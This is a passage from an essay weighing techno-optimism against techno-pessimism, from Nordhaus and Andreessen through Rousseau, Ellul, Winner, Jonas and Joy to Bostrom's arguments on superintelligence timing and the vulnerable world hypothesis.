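Optimists also argue that nearly all the value inventors create goes to other people. They cite a 2004 working paper in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations to society, after subtracting the cost of producing them.

Nordhaus used productivity growth in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001 to measure how far innovation had lowered production costs. He then looked for signs of those savings in company profits above the normal return on capital. He concluded that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of what an innovation saves, and that their share then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as competitors catch up.

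Suppose an invention saves $100 a year. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 16 years, the innovator has kept about $34 of the $1,600 saved, or roughly 2 per cent, and customers have received the rest through lower prices. Nordhaus discounts later years instead of stopping at a particular one, but he reaches his result in the same way.

Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on a free-market economics blog, describes this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. Marc Andreessen infers that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

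The estimate concerns how people divide the gains from innovation, so it can't show that a particular innovation produces gains. It is an average for a whole economy, and productivity statistics leave out most harm to third parties. If a tobacco company finds a cheaper way to make cigarettes, measured productivity rises, with no deduction for the lung cancer the cigarettes cause.

Harms also spread beyond the innovator. A company that keeps 2 per cent of the benefits of its product may bear an equally small share of the damage to strangers. Nordhaus's result, like high estimates of the returns to science such as Matt Clancy's, is a good reason to subsidize research. But it gives no reason to expect inventors to avoid doing harm.

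### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) comes closer than perhaps any other prominent writer to claiming that all technological progress is good. He believes everything good is "downstream of growth", and that technology is the only perpetual source of growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He says more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He calls for accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, which he says would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire.

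Even Andreessen accepts that technology creates problems and that machines take some choices away from people. He claims that further technology will always more than make up for this, which is not quite the claim that every invention is good. He quotes Deutsch and names him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but leaves out Deutsch's warning that nothing guarantees our survival.

His evidence is also selective. He lists the Green Revolution, electric light, vaccines and other successes, but no failures. He discusses nuclear weapons only to endorse a 1953 official's description of them as a shield "against the barbarians". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objected that he was attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. This seems fair. Few of the people he calls enemies oppose vaccines or electric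 light, and the argument with them is about particular technologies.

### Deaths from delay and deaths from haste

In the manifesto's most extreme passage, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths that the unbuilt AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

He is right that delay can kill. The economist Douglas Gollin and colleagues estimated that if the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world in 2010 would have been about a sixth lower. But "murder" is the wrong word, because murderers intend to kill, whereas a regulator who delays a useful technology at worst fails to save people. If failing to bring a cure sooner were murder, anyone who invested in a photo-sharing app instead of a drug company would be guilty of it.

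Andreessen also counts only the deaths that slowing AI would cause. If people who slow AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented, people who rush it are responsible for the deaths that more care could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting each death equally, the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the probability of such a catastrophe by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. It is uncertain whether a year of safety work would achieve that, and Andreessen doesn't consider the question.

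In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts both the deaths that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) might cause and those it might prevent, and still mostly favours moving quickly. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

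This figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also considers how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, though it can be longer if the risk is very high and falls slowly. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly until it is ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. So even a calculation that favours speed contradicts the claim that any slowing leads to deaths.

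In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, that few people would accept a large risk of dying soon in return for a chance of living for a thousand years, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. That limit makes Bostrom's paper a fair test of Andreessen's argument, which is also about people alive now, but a poor guide to policy by itself.

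Since 2023, Andreessen and his allies have put much of their effort into politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to technology start-ups. In August 2025, their firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. On 1 January 2026, the firm reissued a 2023 podcast episode in which the two men defend the manifesto.

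Other accelerationists now favour a slower pace. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power, an example Andreessen himself uses, gives some support to the idea that haste can cause delays. He blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build more reactors, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn the public against reactors. Accelerationists who want AI to avoid the same fate therefore have good reason to care about preventing accidents.

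### Adaptation and resources

The objection that people get used to their gains does little to weaken the argument from the historical record, which rests largely on longer lives and less poverty. Danaher notes that even the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that whole societies adapt in this way, concedes that the effect may apply only to subjective satisfaction. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce thinks technology might one day raise the level of happiness to which people return, though this is speculative.

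The objection about resources is more serious. Optimists point out that products need less and less material. Danaher cites Andrew McAfee's example of aluminium drinks cans, which weighed 85 grams each in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. Critics reply that total use of a material may rise even as each product needs less of it. Each can now needs 15 per cent of the original metal, so cans use less aluminium in total only if their number has grown less than 6.7-fold. World production of new aluminium for all purposes rose from about 1.5 million tonnes in 1950 to about 70 million in the early 2020s.

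Andreessen makes the same mistake about carbon. He correctly says that Americans emit less per person than they did 100 years ago. But warming depends on total emissions, and the American total has more than doubled because there are about three times as many Americans.

Optimists can reply that a rising total matters only if the resource is running out or its use does damage. In 1980, Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next decade, and all five did. He was somewhat lucky, as he would have lost the same bet over most ten-year periods since 1900. Still, Simon's mechanism probably works well enough for cans, because aluminium is abundant and recyclable.

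Simon's argument works much less well for the climate. Scarcity leads people to look for substitutes because it raises prices, but in most of the world nobody pays for putting carbon dioxide into the air. Total emissions can still fall. Britain has roughly halved its domestic emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown, but it did so partly through taxes, subsidies and legal targets, and some of the goods it buys now cause emissions abroad instead. For problems like this, Simon's argument works only if governments create the price signal it depends on.

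### Who received the gains

Some people can also lose out while the average person gains. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically make workers better off. Their main example is early industrial Britain. In a review of the book titled *Live Long and Prosper*, Loungani (2023) reports their claim that machines did not raise workers' incomes there for almost a hundred years.

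The cotton industry shows how the same kind of progress can help workers and then ruin them. As the MIT Stone Center (2026) explains, spinning machines came first and made yarn cheaper, which benefited hand weavers. Then factories adopted power looms, which did the weavers' work. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that hand weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery would help workers, but he changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

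Andreessen names Ricardo as another patron saint and uses his theory of comparative advantage to argue that technology can't cause mass unemployment. According to the theory, people gain by specializing in whatever they do relatively well, even if someone else does everything better. But it doesn't predict how much they will earn. Hand weavers in 1820 still had work, for less than half their former pay. Andreessen also argues that technology raises wages by making workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks for workers or enough extra hiring elsewhere, and that workers need the power to claim a share of the gains.

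The optimists' best reply is that early industrial wages grew slowly because there was little growth to share. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours innovation, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that between 1770 and 1820 real wages rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by 16 per cent. Workers as a whole therefore received most of the growth. If these figures are right, the claim that wages did not rise for "almost a hundred years" is too strong, though economists still disagree about wages in this period.

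But a small average rise can coincide with disaster for one trade, and 14 years of falling pay is a large part of a working life. The weavers' descendants gained enormously from industrialization, but that did nothing to compensate the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that societies should steer innovation away from replacing workers. The economics writer Noah Smith finds this unconvincing in Noahpinion's *Book review*. The conclusion doesn't follow from the history alone, because a society could instead let automation proceed and compensate the people who lose by it.

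### What survivors can infer

Even a record of steady and widely shared improvement would be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Jason Crawford, himself an advocate of progress, gives an example in *How technocracy made us doubt progress*. By 1913, the leading Western powers had enjoyed four decades of relative peace, and the industrialist Andrew Carnegie declared that the end of war was as certain as day following night. The First World War began the next year. Crawford accepts that technology made war deadlier, and thinks it was a grave mistake to assume that moral progress would keep pace with material progress.

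The same problem applies to the period since 1945, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. If the risk of a nuclear war that destroyed civilization had been 1 per cent a year, the probability of surviving 81 years would have been 44 per cent, so survival would not be very surprising. But at that rate, the probability of surviving the next 300 years would be about 5 per cent.

Survivorship weakens the inference further. Imagine 1,000 civilizations that each face a 1 per cent risk of destruction a year, and another 1,000 that each face a 0.1 per cent risk. After 81 years, about 443 of the first group and 922 of the second remain, and historians in all of them can report that their civilization has never been destroyed. On one view, this record is no evidence about the risk, because any historian would see the same record. On another view, survivors should think it more likely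 that they live in a safer civilization, since more of those survive. The second view gives optimists more support, but even on that view the record favours the lower risk by only about two to one.

Optimists can reply that if new technologies often came close to ending civilization, history would contain many lesser disasters and narrow escapes, since these leave survivors to record them. This is a good reply for dangers that vary in size, such as industrial accidents, where a long run of small and declining losses is evidence of safety. It is much weaker for a technology whose first serious failure could kill everyone. It also requires optimists to count the narrow escapes that did happen, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which a list of successes like Andreessen's leaves out.

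## The pessimist case

Many pessimists accept the figures on health and poverty. Fritts (2022), in *Kill-Switch Tractors and Techno-Pessimism*, takes techno-pessimism seriously but calls it undeniable that people are healthier, better fed and better protected from disease. Pessimists usually argue that progress damages something the figures don't measure, such as character or freedom, or that it exposes humanity to dangers so large that past gains give no reassurance.

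### Character and dependence

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that progress damages character. In 1750 he won a prize from the Academy of Dijon for his *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*. The academy had asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals, and Rousseau answered that it had corrupted them.

He claims that virtue has declined wherever learning has advanced, as regularly as the tides. In his account, Egypt, Athens, Rome and Constantinople became learned, then corrupt, and then fell to rougher peoples, while Sparta and the early Persians stayed ignorant and strong. Learning might do this damage because it depends on idleness and luxury and leads people to reward talent over integrity. It also teaches them a politeness that hides their intentions, so nobody knows whom to trust. He infers that progress caused the corruption.

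Rousseau's historical evidence is weak. He writes that Egypt became the mother of philosophy and the fine arts, and that the Persian king Cambyses conquered it soon afterwards. But Cambyses invaded in 525 BC, when the great pyramids were about 2,000 years old. Every ancient state fell, including Sparta, so anyone looking for learned states that fell was certain to find some. Rousseau also measures virtue largely by success in war, and Sparta's warriors lived off the forced labour of the helots. By a more ordinary measure, the homicide rate, morals have improved. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that Western Europe's yearly rate fell from between 20 and 40 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to around one in the twentieth century. Learning may not have caused this improvement, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

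Rousseau didn't want everyone to give up science. He admired Bacon, Descartes and Newton, and wanted kings to take such people as advisers. When critics attacked the essay, he replied that burning the libraries would return Europe to barbarism without restoring its morals.

Rousseau has a better argument in a footnote. When Alexander the Great wanted to keep a people of fishermen dependent on him, he made them give up fishing and eat what other people ate. Rousseau concludes that every new need is another chain. Fritts gives a modern example. In 2022 Russian troops stole about $5 million worth of John Deere tractors and combines from the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and John Deere disabled them remotely. The activist Cory Doctorow asked why the machines had a remote switch, since nobody at the company could have foreseen the theft. Farmers with such machines grow far more than their ancestors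 did, but a distant company can stop their work. That dependence is a real drawback, and crop yields don't measure it, even if depending on the weather and the landlord was usually worse and the law can limit what a manufacturer does.

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental activist who converted to Orthodox Christianity, extends this complaint to a whole way of life in *Against the Machine* (2025). By "the Machine" he means the combination of money, state power and technology that remakes the world to suit human wants. He thinks that people need roots in a past, a people, a place and prayer, and that the Machine dissolves these because they obstruct its growth. In his view, further progress therefore makes life less human, even if also longer and richer. His remedy is mainly personal restraint. Some people will refuse digital technology altogether, and others will set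 limits on how they use it.

The best reply is that rooted life was mostly hard and often oppressive. Streeten (2003), in *Technological Nightmares*, has his own worries about technology, but he describes the pre-industrial village as a place where men, women and children did exhausting, unremitting work. Readers who don't share Kingsnorth's faith also have less reason to blame modern unhappiness on the decline of that faith.

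Part of his argument still holds despite this reply, because people can lose something they value without choosing to. Suppose each household in a village gains by buying a car. Once most of them have bought one, the shop and the bus service close, and the households without cars are worse off than before. Even some car owners may prefer the old village. Each purchase was sensible, and only a collective decision could have prevented the result.

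### Whether technique escapes human choice

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul believed that modern societies had largely lost the ability to make such decisions. *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", his term for every method that people have rationally developed for efficiency, including advertising and administration as well as machinery. Ashcroft, in *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, groups him with Herbert Marcuse, Hannah Arendt and Lewis Mumford, who all wrote during the Cold War and thought modern faith in technology would end in catastrophe.

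Ellul's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In every field, people compare methods by their efficiency.
2. Once they know which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to choose, because anyone who prefers another will lose to rivals.
3. Each technique creates problems that people can solve only with more techniques, so techniques multiply and join into a system.
4. Moral objections carry no weight in the comparison, because they are not about efficiency.
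5. So technique develops by its own logic, and people adapt to it.

Andreessen would accept much of the third step but regards it as good news. Ashcroft objects that the promise of a technical solution lets politicians avoid the burden of social, political or economic ones.

Ellul's critics doubted that technology could have a will. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) reports that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay Ellul contributed to a conference, but complained that he "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

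If Ellul is right, no society can turn down an efficient technology. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences. These are poor tests of his claim because the airliner would have been expensive to run and the defences were unreliable, so Ellul could say that efficiency decided both cases. Germany's closure of its last three nuclear power stations in 2023 is a better test, because they still worked and the reasons for closing them were largely political.

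People also adopt inefficient technologies. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes how Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. The machines made worse castings than the skilled workers had, at a higher cost. But unskilled workers could run them, which let McCormick get rid of the men who had organized a union. After three years the union was gone and he abandoned the machines.

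Ellul could answer that the machines were an efficient technique for breaking a union. But if "efficient" means useful for whatever someone wants, the first step of his argument is true of any choice, and we learn nothing about technology from it. Deutsch's principle has the same weakness when he counts every failure to prevent an evil as ignorance.

The more modest claim that competition makes harmful technology hard to prevent is much easier to defend. Suppose that ten rival companies could each build a profitable but harmful device, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing in any given year. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten refuse is about 35 per cent in one year and about half a per cent over five years, so somebody will almost certainly build the device even though every company is free to refuse. The odds improve if there are fewer rivals or if they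 can bind one another. The missile defence treaty, for example, lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. People can therefore influence how far technology escapes their control, which Ellul's stronger claim denies.

### Machines that distribute power

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argues that technologies have political properties and do not develop by an internal logic alone. People can design a device so that it settles a dispute in their favour, and some technologies require or favour a particular form of authority. This goes further than Miller's claim that artefacts can embody values, because Winner is concerned with who ends up in charge.

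Winner's best-known example has been disputed. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, put about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to Winner, who relies on a biography by Robert Caro, Moses wanted to stop buses, and so keep poor and Black people away from the public park at Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces the story to two interviews, at least one of them almost half a century after the event. He adds that American parkways excluded buses anyway, with apparently one exception, and that visitors could reach the beaches by other roads. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, but the bridges may have had nothing to do with race. In a preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner replies that whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire people to look for other examples.

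The mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, is a much better example, and it doesn't depend on anyone having secret motives. It cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanization. The harvester saved $5 to $7 a ton, or about a third of a cent a pound. On income, an optimist could fairly reply that small savings for millions of people add up and that many of the workers found other jobs. But the harvester also concentrated control of the industry, and cheaper tomatoes don't reverse that.

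Winner's clearest case of a technology that *requires* a form of authority is the atom bomb. Any state that has one, whatever its politics, needs a rigid chain of command to control it. He takes seriously the worry that such arrangements will spread. If power stations ran on plutonium, for example, governments might use the risk of theft to justify wiretaps, informers and even martial law. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state.

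France is a good test of this prediction. It gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, has reused plutonium as fuel since the 1980s, and is still a democracy. Strict security at its nuclear plants has not spread to the rest of society. Nuclear weapons are less reassuring, since an American president can make the country's most important decision, to launch a nuclear attack, without asking Congress.

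Winner concludes that societies should examine new technologies as carefully as new laws, and do so early, because investment and habit soon make choices hard to undo. This conclusion also counters the claim that nobody should have the power to stop progress. McCormick and the large tomato growers already had power over other people's working lives, and the open question was whether anyone else would have a say.

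### When humanity is at stake

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethics around mistakes that, unlike bad laws, would leave nobody to correct them. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he observes that the ancient Greeks thought the earth and sea were inexhaustible and that humans affected nature only superficially, so their ethics could ignore the distant future. Because modern technology can wreck the biosphere or end the human species, Jonas infers that its users have duties to people who do not yet exist. He grounds these duties in metaphysics, not religion, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979.

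He proposes giving the bad forecast more weight than the good one in such cases, a rule he calls the heuristics of fear. He has three main reasons. Nobody can predict the long-term effects of a powerful technology with confidence. Humanity can do without a great improvement, or wait for it, but cannot recover from extinction. And nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of future people to make life better for those alive now.

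Forecasts of doom have often been wrong, but Jonas doesn't think this discredits them. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his argument that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when the doom doesn't come. Streeten makes a similar point about the biblical prophet Jonah, who was furious when the people of Nineveh heeded his warning and God spared them. But Streeten also points out that such prophets can never be proved wrong, because if disaster doesn't come, they can say that people listened.

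We can partly escape this problem by checking whether anyone listened to the warning. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Governments phased them out, and the layer is recovering, so the warning deserves credit. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s no matter what emergency programmes anyone started. Those deaths didn't happen, and he can't credit his warning for that, because he had said no programme could prevent them.

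A more serious objection to Jonas's rule is that doing nothing can also be catastrophic. Suppose that some research would double everyone's income but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Jonas would forbid it, and most people would probably agree. Now suppose that the research would also protect us from a natural disaster that otherwise has a 3 per cent chance of ending humanity. Extinction is the worst outcome of both choices, so we cannot use the rule to choose between them. We have to compare the probabilities instead, and extinction is less likely if we do the research.

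Jonas can partly answer this, because he allows people to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, though not to achieve the greatest good. Nature also appears to be less dangerous than the example assumes. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall inferred from our species' roughly 200,000 years of survival that the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7 per cent a century. Survivorship bias weakens this inference, as it does the optimists', but mammal species typically last around a million years, which also suggests a low risk. A technology that removed every natural threat to our existence for a century would therefore make us safer only if its own risk of causing extinction was below about 0.7 per cent.

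The objection has more force when other people have already created the danger, or when inaction would kill millions without ending the species. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would not justify giving up a vaccine certain to save a million lives. Jonas's rule therefore needs a probability below which a danger does not count, and people will disagree about where to set it. Critics have also accused Jonas of authoritarianism, because he considered whether an ecological crisis might make tyranny necessary.

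Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. He warned that their products might copy themselves, so a single mistake or attack could spread without limit. These technologies also required knowledge more than rare materials or large factories, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy doubted that any defence would be reliable, so he raised the possibility that scientists should voluntarily give up some research in these fields (Dixon, *Manifest Technology*).

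Joy's critics disputed both the danger he described and his remedy, relinquishment. The chemist Richard Smalley thought that self-copying molecular robots were impossible and, according to Streeten, called Joy's future "just a silly nightmare". *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it and would drive the work underground, away from the people developing defences.

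After 26 years, Joy looks wrong about how much research to give up but partly right about the principle. Nobody has built the robots he feared. If scientists had given up genetic engineering and nanotechnology in 2000, they would probably not have developed the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which carry genetic instructions into cells inside tiny fatty particles. Yet the July 2026 American policy on gain-of-function research applies something like his proposal to a small part of biology.

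### Do pessimists deny the benefits?

Deutsch's general objection to pessimism about progress is that it depends on cynicism. By this he means the denial that apparent improvements really are improvements, rather than the belief that people are corrupt. He argues that progress has so plainly reduced suffering that a pessimist can condemn it only by explaining the benefits away.

The charge that pessimists deny technology's benefits is fair to some of what Rousseau wrote. He cites the Romans' banishment of medicine as if it counted against medicine, and suggests that burning the library of Alexandria might have been the finest act of a pope's life. The charge is less fair to Kingsnorth, who can accept that comfort and long life are good while caring more about other things. Oxford University Press describes critics of optimism who accept that technology has improved our living conditions but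 question whether we are much better off than our ancestors.

The charge hardly applies to Joy, who made his career in computing and objected to particular lines of research. It applies to Jonas only where he doubted that abolishing death would be good, because a world without deaths would have little room for births. Deutsch, who regards ageing as a problem for medicine to solve, would presumably call that cynicism. But Jonas's rule doesn't depend on this doubt, and would apply even if every past invention had been beneficial. To answer the rule, Deutsch has to rely on his other argument, that caution leaves us without the knowledge we will need.

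Every pessimist has to account for advances in medicine. In 1811 surgeons in Paris removed the novelist Fanny Burney's breast without anaesthetic, and she wrote afterwards that she had screamed for as long as they were cutting. Surgeons began to use ether widely only after a demonstration in Boston in 1846. In Rousseau's France, roughly half of all children died before adulthood. Anyone who thinks people then had better lives on the whole must argue that virtue or rootedness outweighed such suffering, even for parents whose children died.

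Pessimists also cannot easily argue that these benefits are inseparable from technology's harms. Ellul saw technique as a single system, so that a society cannot keep the good parts and refuse the rest. But most countries vaccinate their children and have no nuclear weapons. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 needed little more than cowpox and a lancet. Streeten includes polio vaccine and painless dentistry in a long list of inventions that did few of the harms usually blamed on technology. Ellul could correctly reply that modern vaccines depend on the same chemistry, factories and transport as modern weapons, but countries with all of these have still refused nuclear weapons.

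Jonas and Joy can accept vaccines and anaesthesia without reservation. They have to show that a particular new technology could do irreparable harm, and that giving it up would not expose people to something just as bad.

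## New means of killing

Weapons are the technologies most likely to do the irreparable harm that Jonas and Joy feared. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the most developed account of how a single invention could cause it. Bostrom calls the effect of invention so far "overwhelmingly positive", but he thinks we owe our survival to luck.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn a great many white balls, some grey ones and no black one. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

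Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and some glass would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If President Roosevelt closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Governments could confiscate batteries and glass, but both are everywhere. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity, and face execution for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight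 civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb.

The physics of nuclear bombs happens to make them expensive to build, but nobody in 1933 could have known that it would. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not why the bombs are expensive. He also notes that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

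Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition as long as it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
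- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination, especially where countries' vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the population at the time. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

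### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | Safe first strike |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Worse global warming |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating risk | Surprising strangelets |

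The more a weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still fall under Type 1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Deutsch's guess of one in 100 million would mean about 80. Either number is far too high if one person could end civilization with the weapon.

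A Type 2a catastrophe does not require fanatics. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after any attack. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, so fear of an imminent attack would have been enough to give either side a reason to strike first.

Type 2b needs no powerful actors either. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world would face 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, and every driver would contribute a little to the disaster. Bostrom suggests that half the world's people might do something collectively ruinous to save less than 1 per cent of their annual income.

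The example for Type 0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

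A black ball would damage the optimist's case much more than an ordinary harmful invention, because it would also wipe out the benefits of all the white balls. A claim about *all* technological advance also covers future inventions, so an unconditional optimist has to be confident that the urn contains no black ball.

The balls drawn so far don't justify that confidence. Suppose people have made 10,000 major inventions and none was a black ball. Ignoring survivorship bias, this is good evidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are black. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the next 10,000 inventions would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one black ball.

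### Antidotes

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends fast and free invention. It argues that even if there are black balls, speed may be the best protection, mainly because the danger of an invention depends on what people have already invented. An engineered germ is much less dangerous in a world with cheap vaccines, good masks and stronger immune systems. Nielsen agrees that danger depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics, since whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

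The essay also argues that if every black ball has an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the black ball or with it. Drawing more balls at once does raise that chance, but the effect can be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes first or in the same handful is only about 55 per cent, and if they draw fifty at a time, it is about 75 per cent.

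The essay also argues that faster progress shortens the dangerous period between the arrival of a weapon and that of its antidote. As the earlier example of the weapon and the inspections showed, this happens only if progress on the antidote speeds up too.

An antidote can also exist for months before it protects people. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. By the time the first countries began mass vaccination that December, the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people. A vaccine has to reach most of the world to stop a pandemic that an attacker may be able to start with a single successful attack in one place.

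The essay's stronger point is that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. It therefore argues that there is more to fear from the worldwide surveillance Bostrom considers as a remedy than from the weapons themselves. Nielsen is also very reluctant to accept that remedy.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

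Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen thinks many technology enthusiasts take this for granted and refuse to argue for it. He once believed it, but now has doubts.

Both hypotheses are hard to test because they concern every technology that anyone could ever invent. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would think one impossible until they had learned a lot of chemistry. They could then start a fire that burned across the planet. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable for a very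 long time without suspecting it.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. The record so far supports him. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The deadliest terrorist attack is still that of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners.

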